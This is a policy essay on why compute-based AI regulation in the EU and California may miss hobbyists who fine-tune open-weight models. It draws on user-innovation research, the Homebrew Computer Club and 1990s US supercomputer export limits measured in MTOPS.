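# Hobbyist Innovation Communities and the Limits of Compute-Based AI Governance

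## Training compute, open weights and regulatory thresholds

Compute-based AI governance means deciding whether to regulate an AI model based on how much computation, or compute, was used to train it. The European Union and California both do this. The approach is based on the observation that the most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs, which only a few wealthy organisations can afford. A law that covers only those runs should therefore reach the models most likely to cause serious harm without affecting other developers.

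Hobbyists are among the people whom regulation based on training compute does not cover. A hobbyist here is someone who modifies or builds models out of interest or for personal use, without being paid by an employer. Several leading developers publish finished models for anyone to download, and amateurs, students and independent researchers alter these models and publish the results, often for free. Hobbyists' changes usually take a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so they fall far below any legal threshold. Whether that matters depends on how much capability hobbyists can add.

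### Weights, training and release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Its input and output consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and usually largest training run, the developer feeds in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

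Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It adjusts the model's weights in much the same way as the earlier training and differs mainly in scale. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, for instance to make them follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, for instance to improve its performance in a minority language or to stop it refusing such requests.

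Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights stay fixed, a user supplies some text, and the model produces more.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and the training code. This omission is a limited obstacle for hobbyists, because the weights hold what the expensive computation produced. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. A company can monitor, repair or withdraw a closed model, but it can't do so with weights it has published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most of this sharing happens, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies survive on other sites and on private disks. In early 2026 the report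 estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

In this report, "base model" means the released model that someone modifies, whether or not its maker has already fine-tuned it, and "derivative model" means the modified version.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP can be easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

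A short formula estimates the distance:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The factor of six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They left out a term that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, because it was small for the models they studied. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the rule.

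Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The same formula gives the total stated in one of the EU guidelines' worked examples, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the example.

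The formula also shows why modifying a model takes so little compute. Fine-tuning all the weights of that 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels' worth of text, takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, 1.5 million times less than the pretraining run. N is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from D.

Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 8-billion-parameter model uses about 16 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes. That is trivial for one user, but every request adds to the total, which for a popular service can exceed the compute used in training.

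### A scale in card-years

Compute figures such as 10^23 FLOP are easier to grasp as the time one consumer graphics card would need. These cards are sold mainly for video games, and they are what a hobbyist is likely to own. The conversion assumes a card that runs continuously at 10^14 FLOP per second.

NVIDIA, which makes many of these cards, lists a peak of 209.5 trillion FLOP per second for its RTX 5090 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The peak is 165.2 trillion for the older RTX 4090, 112.6 trillion for the RTX 5080 and 61.7 trillion for the cheaper RTX 5070. The assumed speed is therefore a little under half of the 5090's peak and higher than the 5070's.

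Peaks are a poor guide to practice, but people have measured real training speeds, and on the best cards these come out higher than the assumption:

- On a single 5090, *Quartet II* (2026) reports training a 1.1-billion-parameter model at 28,000 tokens per second, which by the 6N rule is about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, got 4,300 tokens per second from a 7-billion-parameter model on one 4090, using faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. That is also about 1.8 × 10^14.
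- Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, pretrained a whole 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens with a cluster of 5090s. The run took 22,514 card-hours, so each card averaged about 2 × 10^14, again with 8-bit arithmetic.

The scale is adequate as a round number, but it underestimates by a factor of about two what the owner of a top card can do with well-written software. It overestimates what people can do with a mid-range card, or with a card they also want to use for games.

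At this speed, one card performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP a year. The table includes the three legal thresholds discussed below.

| Job or legal line | FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 80 minutes |
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 32 years |
| Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 230 years |
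| EU line for systemic risk | 10^25 | 3,200 years |
| California's line for frontier models | 10^26 | 32,000 years |

A card-year only measures an amount of compute. Owners of 3,200 cards in 3,200 homes could not simply pool them to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, because the chips in a pretraining run have to exchange results constantly and home connections are slow. Even within a single workstation, recent gaming cards cannot communicate directly, so Schultheis and Alistarh had to route traffic between them through the computer's main memory.

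### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, just after the EU and the United States had adopted it. Much of its appeal is that it is available early enough for a regulator to act before a model reaches the public. A developer can multiply N by D before training starts, and has to in order to book the chips, whereas test results are available only once there is a model to test. Cloud companies can also check the figure against their own records of chip use without seeing the model or its data.

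Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, changes with the size of its training run. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when developers divide the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute thus cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

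If methods stay the same, a developer who uses less training compute to stay under a regulatory threshold gets a worse model. But methods improve. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of compute about every nine months, so the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model each year.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the precautions required should depend on the test results.

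At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre chip, one estimate puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. The estimate describes that price as optimistic and excludes staff and failed experiments. A high threshold therefore applies to developers who can afford lawyers and safety testing, and spares start-ups, academics and individuals. A low threshold does not spare them, because at the same rate a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $70,000, which is a lot for a hobby but within reach of a small company.

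The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP of training compute as the guideline above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose in the EU. Above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

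President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, until President Trump revoked it. Most of these rules leave out inference, the compute used to run a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's systemic-risk rule, the Biden order and Britain's non-statutory guidance, and found that none attached any obligation to inference compute.

### When somebody else has paid for the training

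The argument from cost depends on the assumption that whoever controls a capable model had to pay to train it. With open weights, anyone can download a model that someone else trained. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model is a 16-gigabyte file, so getting the result of 230 card-years of computation takes about as long as downloading a large video game. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a larger open-weight model from 2024, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. That is over 3,200 card-years.

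Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case. They advised regulators not to count it, because measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden and would bring in many more developers. That advice is administratively sensible, but they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning, can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If those estimates are even roughly right, a small amount of compute used after pretraining can raise a model's capability about as much as the additional pretraining compute that separates one threshold from the next.

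Their answer is to test the base model with such improvements already applied, so that the evaluation covers what later users could get out of it. This works for techniques that testers know about at the time, but not for one invented a year after release, when the weights are already on thousands of disks. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements.

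The number of hobbyists also matters. Someone who runs one GPU for a month uses about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 1/4,000 of a 10^24 FLOP pretraining run and nearly 400 times less than the EU's lowest threshold. Ten thousand such people use 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the original developer did, yet each remains far below every threshold. This total probably overstates what they achieve, since many will repeat one another's work or make the model worse. It could also understate it, because hobbyists who publish their results let others start from the improved version.

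When a developer releases the weights of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP or more and thousands of people work on improving it, the effect of rules aimed at that developer depends on what those people produce. The rules cover nearly everything important if the results are mostly variations on what the base model could already do. But if the improvements accumulate into abilities that nobody tested for, training compute is the wrong thing for regulators to measure.

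## Why users innovate and what they can afford to build

Research on user innovation helps predict what those thousands of people will produce. User innovation is innovation by people who expect to benefit from using the result rather than selling it. Much of the research predates language models and concerns physical objects such as laboratory instruments, kayaks and windsurfing boards.

*Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) distinguishes users, who expect to gain from using a product, from producers, who expect to gain from selling it. Boeing produces aircraft but uses machine tools, so it is innovating as a user when its engineers improve a metal-forming machine for their own factory. Most hobbyists who modify language models are users in this sense. So is a bank that fine-tunes a model for its own call centre, although it can afford far more than a hobbyist.

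### Why people build for themselves

A producer recovers its design costs by selling one design to many buyers, so it aims at what many buyers roughly want. People with unusual needs get a product that only approximately meets them. Von Hippel describes a survey of people who used the security features of Apache, a program for running websites. The 19% who had modified the software to suit their own needs were significantly more satisfied than the rest.

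Users could instead pay a specialist to build what they need, but the specialist has different interests. In von Hippel's example, a mountaineer wants a boot that fits a particular climbing technique, but the bootmaker would prefer to use materials in stock and a familiar bonding method. The climber then has to adjust the technique to the boot.

Knowledge of a need is also often "sticky", meaning hard to transfer to someone else. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovation by User Communities* gives the example of software that crashes. The user has the exact conditions of the crash at hand, while an outside developer may struggle to reproduce them. Similarly, a speaker of a minority language can tell immediately which of a model's sentences are wrong, but could hardly write a specification that covers every error. It is easier to correct a few thousand examples and fine-tune the model on them.

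Von Hippel found that innovation is most common among "lead users", who meet a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from a solution. One was Larry Stanley, a windsurfer in Hawaii. In 1978, he and his friends kept coming off their boards in mid-air when they jumped waves, so he tried a board with foot straps. Within a day or two, others in the group had them too. By 1998, more than a million people windsurfed, and a large fraction of the boards on sale included users' inventions.

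The things lead users build are therefore a loose guide to what other people will want later. In a sample of 30 that von Hippel reports, users' scores on a lead-user scale explained about 28% of the variation in how attractive their innovations were to the market.

Many innovators also enjoy the work. Von Hippel compares them to people who do crosswords, who would not thank anyone for a completed grid.

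Users often publish what they build so that anyone may use it without payment, a practice called free revealing. This can be rational even though the innovator bears the expense and others benefit for free. Patents and secrecy also cost money, and someone who never meant to sell an innovation loses little by sharing it. The innovator may also gain a reputation, and other people may improve the design.

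The Apache web server grew out of this kind of sharing. Rob McCool, a student working at an American supercomputing centre, posted his web-server code online. After he left in 1994, eight users combined their fixes to the code and kept developing it. By about 2001 their software ran roughly 60% of websites. People share less when they compete. For example, some firms that build Linux into their devices publish only the code on which they don't compete.

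Some manufacturers encourage user innovation by supplying toolkits. Makers of custom computer chips, for instance, give customers design software with the factory's capabilities built in. The customers, who know what they need, use it to design their own chips. When von Hippel described the practice in 2001, thousands of customers a year were designing billions of dollars' worth of chips this way.

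An open-weight model with free fine-tuning software works much like a toolkit, since the developer supplies the expensive part and users adapt it to their own needs. But a chip company's toolkit keeps customers within limits the company has chosen, whereas someone with a model's weights can change any of those weights.

### How much users invent

In the 1970s von Hippel found that users had developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. *Modeling a Paradigm Shift* (Baldwin and von Hippel, 2011) cites this result and similar ones for oil refining and semiconductor manufacturing. Of 32 major instrument innovations by users, 28 came from users who developed only one each, so these innovators would have been hard to identify in advance.

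Few of these innovators were hobbyists. Those in oil refining were companies, and someone who uses an electron microscope usually has a laboratory to pay for it. Because von Hippel's definition covers both firms and individuals, the figures from these studies are not evidence about amateurs. Other studies, which covered only private individuals, also found a great deal of innovation, though in much smaller projects.

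Nikolaus Franke and Sonali Shah studied four extreme sports clubs and found that 32% of members had developed something for their own use. Every innovator had help from at least one other member, and the average was three to five helpers.

Innovators are easier to find in clubs of enthusiasts than in the general population, so von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers (2010), in *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products*, surveyed the British public by telephone. Of the 1,173 adults surveyed, 365 said they had created or modified a product in the past three years. The researchers then excluded anything the person could have bought, anything done for an employer and anything without real novelty, such as installing a software upgrade. That left 104 people. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 6.1% of British adults, or about 2.9 million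 people, had innovated.

Their inventions included a fishing rod with a large hook for pulling down treetops and a washing machine with a switch that made it only spin. Only 14% involved software. The average project took 4.8 days and cost £101. As far as the inventors knew, other people had adopted 17% of the innovations.

Von Hippel and colleagues estimated that consumers put £3.2 billion a year into innovation, valuing their time at the average wage, compared with about £2.2 billion that British firms spent on research and development for consumer products. The comparison is uncertain because the firms' figure lies well inside the 95% confidence interval for the consumers' total, which runs from £1.3 billion to £5.8 billion. Most of the consumers' total is the value assigned to their time, not money they spent. The innovators also reported an average of eight projects each, and the researchers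 checked only the most recent one.

The fall from 365 to 104 shows how unreliable people's own reports of innovation are, but also how strictly the researchers screened them. The researchers also tested for the bias that would arise if innovators were more willing than other people to answer a survey about innovation. Using the same methods in the Netherlands, they telephoned patent applicants, engineers and members of the public, and got response rates of 35%, 32% and 31%, which are not significantly different.

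Critics can also object that researchers choose fields in which users are already known to have succeeded. Surveying a representative sample of the public resolves this objection for how often people innovate, but not for how important their innovations are, since a hook on a fishing rod is unlikely to change an industry. The evidence that private individuals can produce innovations a whole field comes to rely on still comes mainly from fields like kayaking.

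### Fifty years of kayaks

*User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency* (Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen, 2011) examines whitewater kayaking, a field chosen partly because Hienerth had already documented its history. The researchers searched five decades of magazines for equipment innovations and asked four experts which had been important. Of the 108 innovations on the final list, users had developed 94 and producers 14. The researchers estimated that, including failed attempts, users spent $2.4 million per important innovation and producers $7.6 million, which made users about three times as efficient.

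Much of that gap comes from two adjustments. Before these adjustments, direct costs for labour and materials were $3.9 million for users, with their time valued at the minimum wage, and $6.1 million for producers. Hienerth and colleagues then added 25% to the producers' costs for overheads. They took 35% off the users' costs because innovators in their survey attributed about that share of their motivation to enjoyment, learning and helping others.

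Users had also done most of their inventing early, when the easy ideas were still available. Between 1974 and 2000, the only phase in which both groups produced important innovations, their direct costs were about equal, at $6.5 million for users and $6.1 million for producers. Thousands of people working in garages, with no one in charge, still did about as well per dollar as professional designers.

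In the early years, people built kayaks from fibreglass, which is cheap and easy to work with. The experts estimated that about half of all active kayakers were inventing something. In 1973 producers began moulding boats in plastic, which users found very hard to modify. Users who kept innovating either stayed with fibreglass or made add-ons for plastic boats. After 2000, around 5,000 innovating users spent about $60 million over a decade and made no innovations that the experts judged important, while producers made four. Hienerth and colleagues attribute the decline in user innovation mainly to a shortage of easy ideas.

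A pretrained model is like a plastic hull in that users can't make one at home. Unlike the hull, it is cheap to reshape.

### Three ways to pay for a design

Baldwin and von Hippel built a simple model of who can afford to develop what. It compares a single user, a producer, and an open collaboration whose members share the design work and publish the result. Each faces up to four kinds of cost:

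- Design cost, d, is the cost of working out how to make the thing. For a language model this includes the training compute.
- Communication cost, c, is the cost of exchanging information about the design with people outside one's own organisation. For a producer it includes marketing.
- Production cost, u, is the cost of turning the design into something usable. For software it is close to zero.
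- Transaction cost, t, is the cost of securing rights, writing contracts and collecting payment.

A project is viable if and only if the value V exceeds the costs for each contributor i whom it needs:

V_i > d_i + c_i + u_i + t_i

People who copy files and give them away have low production and transaction costs. If v_i is the value net of those two costs, the condition becomes v_i > d_i + c_i.

A single user has nobody to coordinate with, so c disappears too and the condition is just that v is greater than d. Suppose someone would pay $100 for a model that writes well in their dialect and can fine-tune one for $30, including rented hardware and their own time. The project is worth doing even if nobody else wants the result.

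A producer has to earn back its costs from sales, so the price multiplied by the number of buyers must exceed d + c. A company that spends $100 million on a pretraining run and $50 million on marketing needs more than 7.5 million customers who pay $20 each, but none of them has to value the model at more than $20.

An open collaboration has to meet two conditions. One is that each member expects to get back more than it costs to take part:

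Σ r_j f_j w_i > c_i

Here w_i is the value to member i of the parts of the design that i can't afford to make alone, r_j is the probability that another member j will contribute in return, and f_j is the fraction of the missing parts that j can supply. The sum runs over all the other members. If 50 others each have a 10% chance of responding with 2% of the missing parts, and those parts are worth $1,000 in total, the expected return is 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $1,000, or $100. Sharing is then worthwhile if it takes less than $100 of a member's time, and uploading a file to Hugging Face takes far less.

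The other condition limits the size of the project. The total design cost must be less than N times v, where N is the number of contributors and v is the average value each places on their own part. Members who join for fun, learning or reputation raise this limit.

Suppose a pretraining run costs $100 million and the finished model is worth $1,000 to each contributor. Even if coordination is free, the run needs more than 100,000 contributors for them to gain more than they spend. If taking part also costs each of them $200 in time and effort, it needs more than 125,000.

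Even this calculation overstates the case for collaboration, because it counts the value of the whole AI model to each contributor, while Baldwin and von Hippel count only the value of the contributor's own part. In their analysis, each member makes a part that is worth making anyway, so they lose little by sharing it and free riders do no harm. But a hundred-thousandth of a training run is useless on its own. Each contributor would pay up to $1,000 towards a model they could download for free if enough other people paid.

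Designing a tool also takes skill. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) points out that this skill was long scarce, so the documented cases cluster among users with unusual technical resources or professional help. Consistent with this, 12.0% of people with a technical education in the British survey had innovated, compared with 4.7% of everyone else. Language models that can write a training script reduce the skill required, which should bring in people who could not have taken part before.

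Baldwin and von Hippel treat regulation as one more transaction cost that reduces the number of viable projects. A fixed cost matters most to small projects. A $5,000 compliance review would add 0.005% to the cost of the pretraining run, but it would make the $30 fine-tune not worth doing for anyone who obeyed the rule.

### Why a training run is hard to divide

Large collaborations depend on modularity. In a modular design, the elements within each module depend heavily on one another but hardly at all on anything outside it. Someone writing a printer driver for Linux, the open-source operating system, has to know the rules for connecting drivers to the system but very little about the rest of it. The original designer of such a system can write a small working core with clear rules for attaching modules, and other people can then add modules that nobody foresaw.

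The legal scholar Yochai Benkler added, in his 2002 essay *Coase's Penguin*, that a project attracts many volunteers only if most of its pieces are small, because volunteers have small and unequal amounts of time to give. The pieces also have to be easy to combine. Wikipedia meets both conditions, since correcting a sentence takes a minute and the correction appears at once.

Pretraining doesn't divide into comparable pieces. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced and can change any of them. One volunteer therefore can't finish the first billion weights while another works separately on the second billion, and nobody can carry out step 5,000 before step 4,999. Participants can divide the arithmetic within a step, but they must combine their results before the next one. Some groups have still pooled computers over the internet for training runs, but they have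 to find ways around this dependence.

Experimenting with pretraining is also expensive. A programmer can often test a software change in seconds, but testing a change to a pretraining method may mean repeating the run, at least on a smaller scale. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) cite Howison's earlier work on the conditions for successful open-source cooperation, which include that the product be cheap to set up and distribute. They judge that most large models released so far do not meet these conditions.

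Much of the other work on language models is easy to divide among contributors. Hundreds of people can each write or correct a few training examples. They can also each write questions for a test of a model's abilities, since the questions are separate. Software for running models on home computers is ordinary source code, so many people can work on it too.

### What to expect from hobbyists

If the theory is right, hobbyists should be good at adapting models, building tools and serving needs too unusual for a company to address. They should be weak where progress requires a single large expense that cannot be split. Removing a model's refusals suits them because some users want it, developers have good reasons not to supply it, and one person can do it and publish the result. However, the theory concerns which projects are worth people's while, and a cheap change can still have a large effect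 on what a model can do.

Baldwin and von Hippel describe the same division of labour elsewhere in computing. Intel designs expensive processors, and companies, individuals and open projects develop hardware and software to go with them. Game studios write engines, and players build modified games on them. In the 1970s, members of the Homebrew Computer Club similarly built their own machines around commercial chips.

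Two studies from 2026 found this pattern among people who use open models. *From OSS to Open Source AI* compared messages from open-source software projects and open model projects. In the model projects, people mostly discussed using the models, and they innovated by fine-tuning them and finding new applications for them. Few contributed improvements to the base model.

Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic and analysed 134 closely, along with 2,270 comments. Members wanted privacy, reliability, room to experiment and freedom from the restrictions companies build into their models. Their joint projects included datasets, tests and software for running models. Both studies looked for user innovation in places where people gather to use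 and adapt models, so they are weak evidence about how often such groups attempt anything bigger.

Lee and colleagues also cite research in which models quickly became obsolete because users switched as soon as a better one appeared. If so, much of the work hobbyists put into a particular set of weights will not carry over to later models. Datasets and programs can be reused, so tools are more likely to produce lasting progress.

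This arrangement also depends on companies continuing to publish good base models. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), the further a company's model is ahead of the open alternatives, the stronger the case for keeping it closed. Hobbyists can therefore expect many of their best base models to come from companies with little or no lead.

User firms have more options than hobbyists. A company that runs a model billions of times can save a lot by making each run slightly cheaper, which can justify spending that no individual could. *Open Sourcing GPTs* cites an argument by Gambardella and von Hippel that firms may collaborate on open alternatives to avoid depending on a supplier. If a hundred firms each valued an independent model at more than $1 million, they could fund the $100 million training run that would otherwise take 100,000 hobbyists, and they could sign a contract obliging each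 firm to pay. At the rental price given earlier, that budget would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross the European and Californian thresholds.

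## What amateur computing achieved, and an earlier attempt to regulate computers by speed

If hobbyists do well at cheap work that many people can share, but depend on companies for anything that takes one large investment, the early years of home computing should show both. The large investment then was in factories to make microprocessors, chips that each hold a computer's whole calculating unit. Hobbyists bought their microprocessors from companies such as Intel, Motorola and MOS Technology.

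Chips sold to the public kept getting faster, and by the 1990s they were undermining American export rules that classified computers by speed. Those rules are a close precedent for classifying AI models by training compute.

### The Altair and the Homebrew Computer Club

In November 1974 Lee Felsenstein shared a garage workshop with Bob Marsh, who was looking for a product to build, possibly a digital clock. In *Homebrew Computer Club*, Felsenstein recalls Marsh coming in with the January issue of *Popular Electronics*, whose cover advertised the "World's First Minicomputer Kit". The kit was the Altair 8800, which a small company called MITS had built around Intel's 8080 processor. The Computer History Museum's *The Homebrew Computer Club* says it was priced under $500 and brought an avalanche of orders.

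On 5 March 1975, 32 people met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, to talk about building computers. According to the first newsletter of the Homebrew Computer Club (1975), six of them had homemade machines running, and several others had ordered the Altair. Its maker, MITS, had shipped about 1,500 and expected to ship another 1,100 that month. MITS had no attachments to sell until it caught up with its orders, so new owners entered programs with switches and read the results from red lights.

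The members discussed what people would do with a computer at home, and suggested text editing, heating and sprinkler control, games, music, small robots and "neighborhood memory networks". The newsletter's editor, Fred Moore, expected that nobody had yet thought of most of the eventual uses. At the end of the meeting, a member held up an Intel 8008 chip, asked who could use it, and gave it away.

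By January 1976 at least 300 people were attending. The Palo Alto Times (1976) found high school students, accountants, physicians and physicists among them. It also described a computer engineer assembling a kit to experiment with algorithms, and a programmer at Control Data, a maker of large computers, who had built his own machine from scratch. Some of these amateurs therefore worked with computers professionally, which fits the British survey's finding that people with a technical education innovate more often.

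### What the hobbyists made

The Altair was easy to extend. Its 18 slots for circuit boards shared a bus, a set of connections with a fixed layout. Anyone who knew the layout could design a board that added memory or a display without understanding the rest of the machine. According to the History of Computer Communications, fifty hardware companies entered the market in 1976. Some sold boards for the Altair and others sold competing computers.

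Hobbyists needed a cheap way to store programs, and ordinary audio cassettes were the obvious candidate. The Homebrew Computer Club's newsletter printed a cassette circuit that Harold Mauch had proposed at a symposium held by the magazine *BYTE*. In a reply published in the January 1976 issue, Mauch explained that the printed circuit contained mistakes and had only ever been a test version, and he enclosed his latest design for readers who wanted to build it (Homebrew Computer Club, 1976). He also said he would soon sell a finished module for $50 to $60. Freely revealing the design lost him few sales, because the people willing to solder a circuit together were mostly not the people who would pay for a finished one.

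Programs were even easier to share. Many members wanted BASIC, a programming language simple enough for beginners. Paul Allen and Bill Gates had written a version for the Altair without having one. According to the Computer History Museum, they tested it on a PDP-10, a large computer shared by many users at once, using Allen's program for imitating an Intel processor. MITS sold their version and paid them royalties.

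Hobbyists could also write a smaller version of BASIC themselves. A publication called *People's Computer Company* had printed instructions for "Tiny BASIC", and by January 1976 it was selling a newsletter about it at $3 for the first three issues.

The issue of the Homebrew newsletter that announced this also carried *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (Gates, 1976), in which Gates complained that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had bought his BASIC, although hundreds of people said they were using it. He and two others had spent most of a year on the program and used more than $40,000 worth of computer time, over 80 times the price of an Altair. Their royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 an hour. He accused most hobbyists of theft and summed up their attitude as "Hardware must be paid for, but software is something to share."

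In Baldwin and von Hippel's terms, Gates was a producer who couldn't recover his design cost. He predicted that copying would prevent good software from being written, and asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing. People were already writing Tiny BASIC for nothing, but it was only a partial answer because the program was small enough to avoid the problem. Apache and Linux were better answers years later, after the internet had made it easy for strangers to combine their work. Copying didn't ruin software sellers either, and Gates's own company later prospered.

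### What they had to buy

At its first meeting of 1976 the club counted the computers its members had running. There were 70. The newsletter lists them by model or processor, and grouping them by chip maker gives these totals:

| Maker of the processor | Working machines |
|---|---|
| Intel | 45 |
| Motorola | 9 |
| MOS Technology | 7 |
| Miscellaneous | 9 |

Of the 45 Intel machines, 28 were Altair 8800s. The other 17 used Intel chips in other designs. Many members therefore did without the leading kit, but they still bought the processor.

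They also depended on factories for lesser parts. Marsh had by then started a company, Processor Technology, and many members were waiting for its video display board. The company had promised delivery by 17 December 1975 but had still not completed it at the end of January, because the chip that generated the shapes of the letters was scarce.

A hobby computer was therefore about as fast as the chip inside it, and it got faster mainly when a chip company brought out a better chip. Hobbyists were the first customers, and they supplied nearly everything that made the chip useful, including storage, displays, programs and ideas about what to use it for.

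Companies soon took over much of this work. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs first showed the Apple I, which used a MOS Technology processor, at a Homebrew meeting and sold it for $666.66. *From ACS to Altair* (2025) describes home computing as following the same pattern as bicycles, cars, aeroplanes and radio broadcasting before it. Scattered hobbyists develop an idea until they can sell it, many small firms enter the market, and eventually a few large ones cut costs enough to drive out the rest. Kayaking followed a similar pattern after plastic boats arrived.

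Langlois (1992), in *External Economies and Economic Progress*, gives another reason why the small firms did so well for a time. The skills needed to build a microcomputer were spread across a network of specialised suppliers, and no single large company had them all. The most successful products let their makers and users draw on that network, while the worst failures came from companies that tried to bypass it. Outsiders could therefore contribute to a successful computer even if they couldn't make most of it themselves.

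The history supports the prediction about who makes what, but it also shows how much can come from the hobbyists' share. Hobbyists helped create a kind of computer that the established manufacturers weren't selling, and it ended up in most homes and offices. They neither built nor tried to build the world's fastest computers, so a government that watched only the most powerful machines in 1975 would have missed their work.

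### How far a base model resembles a chip

An open-weight base model plays much the same role as the 8080 did. A company makes it at great expense, and hobbyists build on it for purposes the company didn't plan. But the two differ in several ways that matter for regulation.

Chips are physical objects, so the member who gave away his 8008 no longer had it, and when chips ran short, people waited. There could not be more hobby computers than processors sold, and a government could have restricted those sales. Model weights, however, can be copied without limit at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. In this respect they are more like Altair BASIC, which also took more computing time to develop than most hobbyists could afford. Once people had copies of it, Gates could only write to them and ask them to pay.

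Hobbyists also couldn't alter a processor. They could add better memory or write cleverer programs, but the 8080 carried out the instructions Intel had designed into it. A model's developer doesn't have this control over weights that others have downloaded.

AI hobbyists have a less secure supply of future products than early computer hobbyists did. Chip makers earned money on each chip, so hobbyist demand gave them a reason to keep selling chips and to make faster ones. AI developers earn nothing directly when someone downloads a model's weights, so they lose no sales by keeping their next model closed. If chip makers had refused to supply hobbyists after 1976, home computing would have stalled at the speed of the chips already sold. If developers stopped releasing weights now, hobbyists could keep copying and modifying existing models indefinitely, but they would lose their main source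 of improvement.

Restricting future releases can therefore slow hobbyists down, but it can't reduce what they already have.

### Export controls measured in MTOPS

For decades the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because such machines help in designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and managing battles. In 1991 the Commerce Department began using a computer's "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether it needed an export licence. Unlike training compute, which counts the operations performed to train a model, MTOPS measures a machine's speed.

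The figure was theoretical because officials calculated it from the design without running any programs. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored factors like how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. A meeting of officials, manufacturers and academics in 1997 concluded that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

Supercomputers were rare when the scheme began, and American companies made almost all of them. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence in 1992, and that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold.

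From 1996 the government sorted destination countries into four tiers with different limits. The first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, while countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the speed above which civilian buyers in that tier needed a licence. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are the general limits from before the tiers existed.

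| Year of the change or its announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

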